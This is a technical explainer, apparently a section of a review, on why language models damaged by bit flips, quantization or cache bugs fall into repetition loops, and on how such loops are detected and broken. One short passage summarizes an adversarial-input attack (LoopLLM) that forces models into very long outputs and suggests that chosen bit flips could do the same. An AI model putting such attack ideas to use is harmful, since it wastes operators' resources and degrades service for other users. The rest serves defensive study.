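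Equal logits can have the same effect. Many language models run on the PyTorch library, whose *torch.argmax* function returns the first position when several numbers tie for the maximum. A bit flip in BF16 could create such a tie. Suppose it turns a weight of 0.02 into 6.8 × 10³⁶, and this weight writes into the residual stream. The next normalization squares the resulting element, and the square is too large even for a 32-bit number, so it becomes infinity. The normalization then divides every element by infinity, which turns the whole vector into zeros. The residual stream carries the huge element to the end of the network, so the final normalization does the same. In a model such as Llama, which adds no constants after that point, all the logits are then zero. Greedy decoding would repeat the first token in the vocabulary endlessly, while sampling would produce random tokens.

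### Wrong positions with a cache

Bookkeeping errors in the software can cause phrase loops even when every weight is correct. *Significant generation degradation and repetition loops when enabling KV-cache for Qwen3-VL*, a discussion on the forum of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, gives an example. A user ran a small Qwen3-VL model twice with greedy decoding, using the same prompt to ask for a description of the same cat photograph. The model wrote a normal description without a cache, but with one it soon repeated "and a, and a" until the output ended. With a correct cache, the two outputs should have been exactly or nearly the same.

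The user had written the generation code by hand. At each cached step, the code gave the model the new token and the cache, but not the token's position or the attention mask, which marks the tokens the model may attend to. A detailed reply attributed the problem to these two omissions and noted that the installed version of Hugging Face's software was older than Qwen3-VL requires. The discussion closed without a maintainer confirming this or anyone reporting that the corrected code worked, so the exact cause remains uncertain. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, independently lists a cache with wrong positions or masks among the causes of repetition loops.

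Wrong positions could plausibly have this effect. With rotary embeddings, attention depends on the distance between two tokens. If a prompt has 300 tokens, the next ones should have positions 300, 301, 302 and so on. If the software instead gives each of them position 0, the distance between any two generated tokens is zero. A head that normally finds the previous token by its distance can no longer distinguish it from one generated twenty steps earlier. The model still has rough information about which words it has generated, but it has lost most of the information about their order, which it needs to continue a sentence.

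Raschka describes several simpler mistakes in generation code. If the code feeds the model the original prompt at every step without adding the latest token, the input never changes, and greedy decoding produces the same token forever. If the code checks for the wrong end token, it keeps generating text after the model has finished. The forum reply points to a possible case of this in the Qwen3-VL code, which checks for a single end token although the model can have two. Correcting the code would remove such outputs without changing the model's weights, even though they look like failures of the model.

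### Endless output on purpose

Attackers can also provoke very long outputs. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that specially chosen inputs can push undamaged models into repetition. Across twelve open models, the average output reached between 70 and 100 percent of the maximum length, and it exceeded 90 percent in eight of them. Llama 2 13B normally wrote 298 tokens per answer but wrote 7,439 under attack, 25 times as many. A request's energy use and running time depend mainly on the length of the output, so the operator pays for useless text and other users may have to wait longer. Chosen bit flips in stored weights could in principle have a wider effect than a chosen input, because every request to the service uses the same weights.

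## Why does damage produce loops rather than random errors?

A damaged model can make isolated mistakes and carry on, fall into a repetition loop, or produce incoherent text. Researchers have suggested several reasons why loops are so common, but most of the evidence comes from intact models. Some well-documented faults in commercial products caused incoherent text instead of loops.

### Telling loops from other errors

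Four measurable properties separate these failures.

| Property | Isolated errors | Repetition loop | Disordered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence between errors | One error hardly changes the chance of another | One repetition makes the next more likely | Errors cluster without a fixed pattern |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | Ordinary | Close to zero | Usually high |
| Chance of recovery | High | Low, and often falling | Varies |
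| Effect of a higher temperature | Usually more errors | Fewer loops | More disorder |

To measure dependence, a researcher can compare the chance of an error right after another error with the overall chance. If errors are independent and affect one token in a thousand, two given neighbours are both wrong about once in a million cases. In a loop, one repeated token almost guarantees the next. The researcher has to judge errors against the task, not against an intact model's predictions for the same text, because an intact model may also continue a loop that is already there, as QwQ-32B did. The two models' predictions could then match at every token.

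Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has the remaining 1 percent, the entropy H is about 0.08 bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. In Mahaut and Franzon's experiments, entropy mirrored the token probabilities. It was low from the start in natural loops, but only after the second cycle in in-context loops. They ran Pythia-6.9b with four-bit weights for this test and found the same trends, but they did not run it at full precision for comparison, so the result doesn't show what the rounding changed.

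Entropy can be as low in the middle of a famous quotation as in a loop, so low entropy alone does not identify a loop. Disordered output can also have low entropy, because a fault that raises a wrong token's logit far above the rest gives that token nearly all the probability.

To estimate the chance of recovery, researchers can cut off an output after the failure begins, sample many continuations and count how many return to useful text. They can also vary the temperature, but its effect on isolated errors depends on their cause. Lowering it reduces sampling errors when the correct token still has the highest logit, but makes an error more likely when damage has given a wrong token the highest logit.

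### How a small risk adds up

A model that rarely enters a loop can still produce most of its output in one. Suppose a hypothetical damaged model makes independent errors with a probability of 0.001 per token. In 10,000 tokens, it gets about 10 wrong, and the rest may still be usable.

A second model makes no isolated errors, but at every token it has a 0.0001 chance of entering a loop with no exit. The probability that it is trapped after n tokens is

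P(n) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This model's chance of having entered a loop is 33 percent by 4,000 tokens and 96 percent by 32,000, which helps explain why short length limits hide loops. At the longer limit, an average of 70 percent of the tokens belong to a loop, even though this model starts to fail only one-tenth as often per token as the first.

An exit changes the result dramatically. If the model leaves a loop with a probability of 0.01 per token, a loop lasts 100 tokens on average, and the long-run share of looped tokens is

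0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

If damage lowers the chance of exiting a loop to 0.001, the share of tokens inside loops rises to 9 percent, and at 0.0001 it reaches 50 percent. Damage can therefore make loops fill much more of the output without starting more of them. Measuring the loop rate at a single length limit cannot distinguish more frequent loops from longer ones. In real models, the exit chance also falls as copies accumulate, because repetition reinforces itself.

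An explanation of loops under damage may thus concern how they start, why they last, or both.

### Copying may survive when finer distinctions are lost

Noise easily changes which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely, but rarely does so in an established loop, where the next token is nearly certain. Moderate damage could therefore disrupt the choices that introduce new content while leaving copying intact.

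Two findings fit this account. Lotfi and colleagues found that rounding changed a model's predictions most where the original model was already uncertain. Pipis and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 implies that a model that cannot tell similar situations apart may take an easy step backward.

Partially trained models offer an indirect comparison. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated text from Pythia-160m at different stages of its 143,000-step training. With random weights, the model produced disordered text even at low temperatures. After about 32 steps, its low-temperature output was mostly simple repetitions such as "the the the". From about 1,000 steps on, it repeated whole phrases and sentences in many patterns.

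A network therefore has to learn something before it can loop, although the simplest loops require very little learning. If damage removed abilities in the reverse of the order in which the network learned them, moderate damage would leave phrase loops, heavier damage would leave single-token loops, and near-total destruction would leave disordered output. The actual order may differ because rounding does not reverse training.

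A model can also lose its ability to copy before it loses other abilities. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) tested how accurately Pythia-14m and Pythia-160m could repeat a sequence of symbols, and both models' accuracy fell sharply near the end of training. But the fully trained Pythia-160m looped at low temperatures in Nakaishi and colleagues' tests. If both teams used the same version, a model can lose much of its accuracy in copying unfamiliar symbols and still repeat its own text.

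A direct test would measure how well the model continues a repeated random string and how well it predicts new text at each level of damage. The explanation would be wrong if copying deteriorated as quickly as prediction but the model still looped more. The quantization studies by Alimaskina, Liu, Lotfi and their colleagues measured answers and reasoning traces instead of copying accuracy.

### The same error at every step

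Rounded weights distort a model in the same way each time it reaches a similar point in the text. Suppose the token that moves the text forward has a logit 0.1 higher than the token that returns to an earlier phrase. A constant error of 0.3 in favour of the second token reverses that order every time, so under greedy decoding the model never moves forward. If the error instead varies randomly each time, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, it reverses the order only about 37 percent of the time, and the chance of five reversals in a row is about 0.7 percent.

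Pipis and colleagues' graph networks made persistent errors of this kind even without damage, and Kolawole and colleagues' puzzle solvers were worse at repairing constant errors than fresh ones. Strong steering is an extreme case because its constant bias can override the text.

A persistent error does not always cause a loop. It can instead produce the same wrong fact each time that fact is needed, or a consistent drift into another language. On WinoGrande, for example, the two-bit Qwen3-32B gave more wrong answers but rarely failed to finish. A loop also requires a path back to the same point. Even a single brief error can cause a loop if it puts a repetition into the text and the intact network continues it.

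Researchers have only partly tested whether damaged models loop because their errors persist. Huang and colleagues found that lasting faults reduced accuracy more than brief ones on tasks with longer answers, but accuracy scores do not show whether lasting faults also cause more loops. If fresh noise caused as many loops as a fixed error of the same size, persistence would not be the reason.

### Repetition as a fallback

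Damage might also lead to loops by making a model uncertain. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models fall back on simpler behaviour when they lack the knowledge a task requires. It distinguishes three fallbacks: inventing plausible but false facts (hallucination), rephrasing earlier statements or following a rigid pattern (degenerate text), and repeating text verbatim.

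The main test used 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The prompts asked for 25 answers, more than any model could give correctly. Under greedy decoding, small Pythia models mostly repeated answers they had already given, while larger models invented more answers. The same shift occurred during training. Pythia-6.9b mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion training tokens, and later gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

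The pattern held without the impossible request. When the prompts did not specify a number, the average number of repeated answers still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the Pythia models got larger, while the number of invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

Within a single list, correct answers usually came first, then invented ones, then repeated ones. The order was far from random for every model and dataset tested. The labels explain part of this order, because an answer can count as a repetition only after it has appeared once, but they don't explain why invented answers tend to come after correct ones.

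If rounding weakens a model in much the same way as less training or fewer parameters, then on this account it should cause more repetition in models that are already weak and more hallucination in strong ones. The quantization results broadly fit this prediction, since the two-bit Qwen3-8B looped on a wider range of benchmarks than the two-bit Qwen3-32B.

Loops in which the model is highly certain seem to contradict the idea that looping is a fallback under uncertainty. Ivgi and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that a model's uncertainty may not show in its logits because a fallback that has already taken over can raise the logits of some tokens. This could reconcile their account with the low entropy that Mahaut and Franzon measured, but it also means that low entropy cannot refute their account.

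A better test would also measure which answers the damaged model can still give. Researchers could choose list questions that the intact model answers completely, damage the model, and then ask it about each missing item separately. If the damaged model started repeating while it could still supply the missing items, lack of knowledge would not explain the loop. That explanation already fits the Phi-4 models poorly, since they often looped after solving a problem.

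Ivgi and colleagues made models uncertain by asking them difficult questions, not by damaging their internal values. They loaded the 70-billion-parameter Llama models in eight bits but did not compare them with higher-precision versions. They also left out Llama 2 13B, the model closest to an accidental test of corruption, because its published weights gave extremely poor results and they suspected a faulty upload.

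In Pythia-12b, raising the temperature reduced repetition but did not restore the missing knowledge. The model hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers, so a lower loop rate can coincide with more errors of another kind.

### A weaker signal to stop

Models end a reply by producing a special end token, and reasoning models also produce a marker that closes their reasoning. If damage lowers the probability of these tokens, a model may keep writing after finishing its answer. With little left to add, it may repeat what it has already written.

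Looping outputs lack the end token. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which presents small models for transcribing scanned documents, describes loops that continue to the generation limit because the model never produces that token. But the missing token may be a consequence of the loop, because once a repeated token has a probability of 99 percent, all other tokens, including the end token, share the remaining 1 percent.

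Self-reinforcement can make the end token unlikely even at the end of a repeated sentence, where stopping would make sense. In an invented example, a model has a 20 percent chance of stopping after each copy of a 12-token sentence, so it stops after five copies on average. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, the average rises to 1,000 copies, or 12,000 tokens. The effect is the same whatever lowered the chance.

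The strongest evidence for this explanation from damaged models is commitment failure, in which a two-bit model has an answer but keeps generating text. The explanation does not cover path-finding failures, in which the model has no answer to submit. Damage can also make a model stop too early, as Wen and colleagues found with some bit flips.

Researchers could test whether a weakened stop signal causes the loops or results from them by giving the intact and damaged models the same finished answers, without any repetition, and comparing the probabilities of the end token. If the probabilities were the same, a weakened stop signal could not explain how the loops start. The closing rates that Alimaskina and colleagues report do not distinguish between these possibilities. Each model was continuing its own text, so an open trace could reflect either a weak stop signal or a loop that began earlier.

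### When damage produces disorder instead

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT produced nonsense after a software update. OpenAI attributed this to the step in which the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, where slightly wrong choices produced meaningless sequences of words. This happened because inference kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a processor, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI does not specify which kernels failed, so the error may have been in the final choice of token or in an earlier calculation.

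Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models between August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) summarizes them as follows:

| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| Errors in routing requests to servers | 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| A misconfiguration of servers with TPUs, Google's AI processors, that caused an error during token generation | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
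| A compiler bug in approximate top-k, a fast way to find the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some Claude outputs contained odd characters or broken code. An unofficial copy of *A postmortem of three recent issues* links these symptoms to misconfigured servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

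A fault that occasionally inserts an unrelated token tends to interrupt copying. If it replaces 5 percent of tokens at random, the chance of repeating a 20-token sentence without error is 36 percent for one repetition and 0.6 percent for five in a row. This could explain why faults in choosing tokens lead to disorder more readily than to loops, but it is an inference from the reported symptoms, since neither company compares the two in its account.

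Severe damage can also destroy the calculations that copying requires. This may be why token corruption dominated at high bit error rates in Wen and colleagues' tests, although that category also includes repeated tokens.

Other damage might act like a change in temperature. Suppose that it multiplies every logit by a factor c. The probability of a token is then proportional to

exp(cz / T) = exp(z / (T/c))

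which is what the intact model would give at a temperature of T/c. At a temperature of 0.6, a factor of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.3, which favours loops. A factor of one half has the same effect as a temperature of 1.2, which favours disorder. Real damage does not scale all logits equally, but researchers could check whether it sharpens or flattens the distribution on average. Greedy decoding would be unaffected, because scaling does not change which token comes first.

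### From periodic to incoherent text

Several groups have varied the sampling temperature to study whether repetitive and incoherent text are distinct states. They borrow the idea of a phase transition from physics, where a large system changes abruptly as a parameter crosses a certain value.

Nakaishi and colleagues replaced each word in Pythia-160m's output with its part of speech and measured how strongly the presence of a proper noun at one position correlated with the presence of another later in the text. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero as the distance increased. At 1.6, it faded quickly. Near 1, it declined as a power of the distance, much more slowly than at 1.6 and similar to the decline in human writing. The total correlation grew in proportion to text length below a temperature of about 1 and stayed finite above it. Larger Pythia models and models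 trained on five other languages behaved similarly.

The number of different repetition periods kept growing as the researchers examined longer texts. The low-temperature state therefore contains a great many possible loops, and a model that escapes from one may enter another.

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen endlessly repeated a passage about devouring a man, a whale and a ship. Mikhaylovskiy places the change from periodic to non-periodic text at about 0.8 and calls it abrupt. But Mikhaylovskiy tested temperatures in steps of 0.3, the nearest being 0.7 and 1.0, so a gradual change between those two would look the same.

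At moderate temperatures, long outputs sometimes went from random text back to readable text and then decayed again. This differs from the trapping example, in which the output cannot leave a loop.

Researchers disagree about the number of transitions and where they occur. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports changes near 0.02 and 0.5, which separate "frozen", sensible and random output. It used outputs of only 10 tokens, too short for most loops. It also suggests that one change may be better described as a crossover (a smooth change without a sharp boundary), because a basic model that samples words only by their frequency showed it too.

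*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses an artificial language instead of a trained network. Each symbol produces two symbols on the level below, so ten levels give a text of 1,024 tokens. Kühn and Rosenow knew all the rules, so they could calculate exact next-token probabilities and apply a temperature to them. Correlations declined roughly as a power of distance at every temperature they tested. They did not find the plateau of an ordered state or a clear change to the rapid decline of a disordered one.

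Low-temperature sampling alone therefore does not create an ordered state in every language. In trained models, learning errors or self-reinforcement may also be necessary, which would fit the finding by Pipis and colleagues that a student model loops more than its teacher. The artificial language is a limited comparison, though, because its fixed tree determines the length and structure of each text in advance, so no text can loop endlessly.

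A model in a loop is both trapped and repetitive, but a low temperature can also trap a model without making it repeat anything. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) used models that fill in missing words to repeatedly replace words in an existing passage. At a temperature of 0.1, a text about rabies kept much of its meaning for thousands of steps. At temperatures above 2, the output became nonsense.

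### What correlation dimension adds

Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare repetitive and incoherent text with a measure from the study of chaotic systems. At each position t, they take the model's log-probabilities for all possible next tokens as a vector xₜ. They then count the share of pairs of positions whose vectors are closer than a distance ε:

S(ε) ∝ εᵈ

The number of vector pairs within distance ε of each other is roughly proportional to ε^d, where d is the correlation dimension. In a loop, the model keeps returning to nearly the same vector, so many pairs remain close even when ε is small, and d is low. Halving ε leaves about a quarter of the pairs when d is 2 but only about one thirty-second when d is 5.

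Long encyclopedia articles had an average dimension of about 6.3, compared with 1.8 for explicitly repetitive patterns and typically more than 10 for shuffled words. A Pólya urn, a random process in which each outcome becomes more likely every time it occurs, had a dimension below 2.

For a closer comparison, Du and Tanaka-Ishii used GPT-4o to write deliberately flawed answers to 20 general questions, and measured them with Falcon3-10B:

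| Type of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

Repetitive and incoherent answers have almost the same low dimension, but perplexity is far below normal for repetitive answers and above normal for incoherent ones. Shuffled words, by contrast, have a high dimension. Incoherent prose written on request may therefore be a poor substitute for the random tokens that a badly damaged model produces.

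Rounding Qwen2.5-32B's weights to four bits hardly changed the average dimension across the encyclopedia articles, which was 5.86 for the 16-bit model, 5.90 with AWQ and 5.93 with GPTQ. Other studies also found small effects from four-bit weights. However, the models were reading existing text, so the result does not show how often they would loop when writing their own.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe degeneration as a sudden, generally irreversible collapse, whereas Ivgi and colleagues describe it as continuous. Ivgi's group divided the number of distinct tokens in model-written biographies by the total number of tokens. This ratio was typically between 0.7 and 0.8 for Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens, but for the weaker models it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

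A sudden collapse can still produce a gradual decline in this score. If a model writes 300 tokens, 220 of them distinct, and then enters a loop that adds no new ones, its score falls smoothly from 0.73 to 0.37 over the next 300 tokens. Averaging many outputs that collapse at different times smooths the curve further. Researchers would have to track the most recent tokens in individual outputs to see how abruptly a model enters a loop.

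## How can a loop be detected and broken?

Software can detect most verbatim loops from the output alone. Breaking a loop requires a change to the sampling, the cache, the precision, the hardware's calculations or the model's training. Some of these changes correct the damage that caused the loop, while others only stop the repetition.

### A simple online detector

Alimaskina and colleagues apply their loop rule while the model is still writing. A program can do this in four steps:

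1. Keep the last 1,024 tokens and a count of every 20-token sequence in them.
2. After each new token, add one to the count of the sequence formed by the latest 20 tokens.
3. When the oldest token leaves the window, subtract one from the count of the sequence that began with it.
4. If any count reaches four, report a loop.

Each new token changes only two counts, so the check takes almost no computation. Because sequences can overlap, a single repeated token triggers the detector after 23 copies. The longest repeated passage it can detect has 334 tokens, because with a longer passage, a fourth occurrence would fall outside the window.

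The same rule can raise false alarms. A table triggers it at the fourth row if the rows share 20 consecutive tokens. Code with four copies of the same boilerplate can also trigger it, as can a list whose entries all end with the same disclaimer. Alimaskina and colleagues don't report how often the detector flags text that isn't looping. More than a quarter of the two-bit Qwen3-32B's flagged outputs on MATH-500 ended on their own. These may have been false alarms, although some may have escaped a real loop.

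A system that writes tables or code could wait for ten occurrences of a passage instead of four. It would then detect a repeated 40-token sentence after 380 tokens instead of 140, and would miss any repeated passage longer than 111 tokens.

Exact matching also misses loops whose wording varies, including semantic loops. If a model repeats a 15-token line and increases a number in it each time, no 20-token sequence recurs. Comparing the meaning of sentences could find some semantic loops, but sound reasoning also restates earlier steps, so this method would need its own test for false alarms. Limiting how much a model may write after its first complete answer is cruder but works regardless of wording.

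Another approach is to detect signs of uncertainty, such as frequent use of "Wait" or high entropy. Alimaskina and colleagues tested an uncertainty detector and a repetition detector, each with the same remedy, on the two-bit Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65 percent to 69 percent with the uncertainty detector and to 73 percent with the repetition detector. Entropy is usually low once a loop is established, which may be why the uncertainty detector helped less.

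### Penalties on repeated tokens

The standard repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already occurred, regardless of how often. The penalty stays the same while self-reinforcement makes the looping token more probable, so the loop can continue. A stronger penalty also discourages spaces and full stops, which every text needs. The frequency penalty grows with each occurrence, so it eventually bans common tokens from long outputs. At a strength of 0.3, it lowers the logit of a comma that has occurred 200 times by 60.

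Ginart and colleagues designed the LZ penalty to target repeated sequences instead of single tokens. It borrows from Lempel-Ziv compression, which saves space by replacing a passage with a pointer to an earlier copy. At each step, the software compares up to 32 of the latest tokens with a window of 512 earlier ones and finds the longest match. It then gives each candidate for the next token a value Δ:

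- Δ = log₂ V if the candidate does not occur in the window
- Δ = log₂ δ if it occurs δ tokens back but does not continue the match
- Δ = log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l·d)) − 1 if it continues a match of length l, found d tokens back

V is the size of the vocabulary. The software multiplies Δ by 0.15 and adds the result to the logit. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a new token has a Δ of about 17, while a token that continues a ten-token match from 100 tokens back has a Δ of −0.88. This lowers the copied token's logit by about 2.7 relative to the new token's. An induction head would promote the copied token, so the penalty directly counteracts copying.

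Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and a 14B model distilled from R1 on AIME and GPQA questions. With the best repetition penalty, up to about 4 percent of outputs still looped at low temperatures, and the frequency penalty did much worse. The LZ penalty nearly eliminated loops, even under greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy. It slowed generation by 0.55 percent in a 1.5B model and 0.03 percent in a 32B model.

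These models had intact weights, and the formula suggests that the penalty could fail on damaged ones. The penalty is at most about 2.7 points. Under greedy decoding, that can overturn a copied token only if the token's probability is below about 94 percent, assuming a single competitor. The penalty therefore has to act in the first few copies, before self-reinforcement raises the probability further. A damaged model with a larger bias towards the copied token would keep looping. The penalty would also miss a repeated 600-token passage, because the earlier copy lies outside the window. Ginart and colleagues expect it to interfere when a user asks for repetition.

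Raising the temperature has limits too, since it hardly helped the two-bit Qwen3-8B.

### Pruning the cache

LoopGuard, the method of Xu and colleagues, deletes the repetitive part of the KV cache so that attention can no longer lock onto it. A monitor examines the last 256 tokens and issues a warning if at least two of three signals are present:

- Fewer than 20 percent of the tokens are distinct.
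- The text compresses to less than 12 percent of its original size.
- The top token has had a probability above 0.9 for six steps in a row.

LoopGuard intervenes only if the repetition also persists, meaning that either the text has hardly introduced anything new for four steps or its end matches a short repeating pattern. It never intervenes in the first 64 tokens or within 32 tokens of the previous intervention.

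It then reduces the cache to at most 1,024 entries. It keeps the first 32 tokens (which usually contain instructions), an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some of the recent text without the repeated blocks. It keeps even less of the recent text if the loop soon returns. The words already written stay in the output, but the model can no longer attend to the deleted copies.

| Prompts and model | Loops, full cache | Loops, LoopGuard | Mean length, full cache | Mean length, LoopGuard |
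|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| Structured data, Llama3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
| Repeated revision, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Repeated revision, Llama3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

Most outputs needed three to five interventions, usually between tokens 800 and 1,300. Timing was important. When Xu and colleagues pruned the cache continuously, 79.8 percent of runs still looped. When they used the probability signal alone, 35.4 percent looped, and about a fifth of the interventions came too early because predictable formatting also produces high probabilities.

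The low loop rates don't mean the outputs were useful. An output counts as a loop only if it has at least 2,480 tokens, so one that stops early with missing or wrong data counts as a success. The main results do not include the accuracy of the extracted data. The revision prompts also told the model to keep repeating a cycle of corrections, so stopping early may not be the right response.

Xu and colleagues checked LoopGuard for side effects on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The F1 score, which measures how well an answer's words match the reference, was 50.5 with a full cache and 53.6 with LoopGuard. H2O scored 33.7 and StreamingLLM 21.1. LoopGuard showed no harm on this task, but its small gain is hard to explain, because a method that reacts only to loops should rarely change a short answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that pruning removed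 distracting context. Tables and code would be a harder test because they can trigger the signals LoopGuard uses to detect loops. The claim that LoopGuard adds little computing time is based on counting operations, not timing them.

### Rerunning at full precision

Alimaskina and colleagues proposed loop rescue, which checks whether the two-bit model wrote a readable answer before it began to loop. If it did, the software returns that answer and stops. Otherwise, the software discards the output and runs the original 16-bit model from the beginning. In a second remedy, used before any loop occurs, the 16-bit model writes a short plan and the two-bit model carries it out.

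| Model and benchmark | Two-bit | With plan | With rescue | With both | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 65.0% | 80.6% | 73.2% | 87.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 52.7% | 65.7% | 74.5% | 80.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 17.2% | 26.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 17.2% | 17.2% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 59.1% |

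Much of this recovery comes from rerunning problems on the 16-bit model. Alimaskina and colleagues don't report how many outputs they reran, but their figures allow an estimate. Returning an earlier answer saves tokens but should rarely change the score, because the answer-extraction program can find that answer in a looping output anyway. If returned answers added nothing to the score, the 8B model's 57-point gain on MATH-500 came entirely from reruns, which would mean rerunning at least 57 percent of the problems. The share would be about 62 percent if reruns were as accurate as the 16-bit model is on the whole test. It could be as high as 90 percent, the 8B model's loop rate.

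The two-bit 32B model relied less on rescue by the 16-bit model. It looped on only 18.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems without a plan, so rescue alone could pass on at most about that many. The plan accounts for 15.6 of the 22.2 points gained with both remedies, which suggests that the two-bit model could still carry out many solutions that it could not plan itself. The 8B model gained only 9.2 points from a plan, so its problems went beyond choosing an approach.

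The next table gives speed relative to the 16-bit model for the four groups of model and benchmark described earlier. The first number is for one sequence at a time and the second is for eight.

| Group | Two-bit | With rescue | With plan and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bit-stable | 2.59 / 1.43 | 3.40 / 1.93 | 2.22 / 1.36 |
| Precision-sensitive | 1.63 / 0.90 | 3.08 / 1.74 | 1.93 / 1.25 |
| Process-degraded | 0.23 / 0.22 | 2.21 / 1.98 | 1.81 / 1.46 |
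| Collapse | 0.44 / 0.42 | 1.09 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.02 |

Rescue is most useful in the process-degraded group, where it turns a large slowdown into a speedup. Weighted by the number of questions, accuracy in this group rose by 5.2 points with rescue alone and by 8.8 with rescue and the plan together, so adding the plan reduces speed somewhat but improves the answers. Rescue makes little sense in the collapse group, where the system ran only slightly faster than the 16-bit model and its average accuracy was 53.0 percent instead of 73.8.

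These speeds are estimates from output lengths and measured token rates, and they don't account for memory. A server that keeps both versions of an 8-billion-parameter model loaded needs about 18 gigabytes for the weights, compared with 16 for the original alone. The combination can save time, but it gives up the memory savings that are often the reason for quantization.

### Catching hardware faults

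Checksums can detect a faulty calculation before it affects the text. When a processor multiplies an activation matrix A by a weight matrix W to get Y, the column sums of A, multiplied by W, should equal the column sums of Y. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by W gives 62 and 72, which are also the column sums of Y. If a bit flip turns 43 into 107, the first column of Y adds up to 126 instead of 62, which reveals the fault.

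This check can't detect the effects of quantization or a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both calculations use the same wrong values. Memory needs separate protection, such as error-correcting codes or a stored checksum of the correct weights.

Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead of checksums by checking only matrices that keep or shrink the length of their input, including the sensitive last feed-forward matrix. This covered 31 to 32 percent of the matrix calculations and prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss from injected faults. The percentage of calculations is only an indirect measure of the overhead, since checksums also require extra memory access.

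They also tested generating the first token twice. After processing the prompt, the software runs the last prompt token through the model again and compares the two results. If the results differ, it starts over. This detected 82.2 percent of the harmful faults they injected up to that point and added 3.37 percent to the time before the first token. It missed some faults that had corrupted the cache, because both runs read the same wrong entries. The check would also miss a fault at token 500, because it covers only the first token.

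Lower precision can itself be a remedy, since bit flips do less damage to integers than to floating-point numbers. Huang and colleagues used eight-bit integers for the last feed-forward matrix in each layer of Phi-3.5-mini. This raised accuracy on the ARC questions from 81.8 to 83.0 percent when there was a fault, but lowered it from 85.2 to 84.4 percent when there was none. With those results, average accuracy improves only if faults affect more than about 40 percent of runs, which is far more than on normal hardware.

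ReaLM, a system by Xie and colleagues, avoids recalculating results when an error is probably harmless. It estimates the size and frequency of errors from the differences between expected and actual checksums. It ignores differences below a threshold, counts the rest and repeats the multiplication only if there are too many. The thresholds depend on how sensitive the matrix is to errors.

ReaLM is meant to let chips run at a lower voltage, which saves energy but causes more errors. In a simulation of OPT-1.3B at 0.72 volts instead of the normal 0.9, errors in the key calculation raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The extra circuits increased area by 1.42 percent and power by 1.79 percent. Compared with earlier methods, ReaLM used 23 percent less total energy for the key calculation, but only about 3 percent less for the attention output and last feed-forward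 matrices, which are sensitive to errors.

ReaLM does not cover generating one sequence at a time, which often uses a different part of the chip. Xie and colleagues also set its thresholds using perplexity and accuracy, which can miss the start of a loop. A system that tolerates the errors ReaLM treats as harmless would therefore need a separate test for loops.

### Training against loops

Training can make a model less likely to loop in the first place. Cardoso and colleagues did this for the DharmaOCR models, which transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. They first trained several small models on correct transcriptions, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For an input x with a preferred output y₊ and a rejected output y₋, the loss is

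ℓ = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. Ordinary training on correct text includes no examples of loops to avoid. Cardoso and colleagues built 49,170 pairs and used looping outputs as the rejected examples wherever possible.

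They counted an output as a loop if it reached the length limit and contained repeated text.

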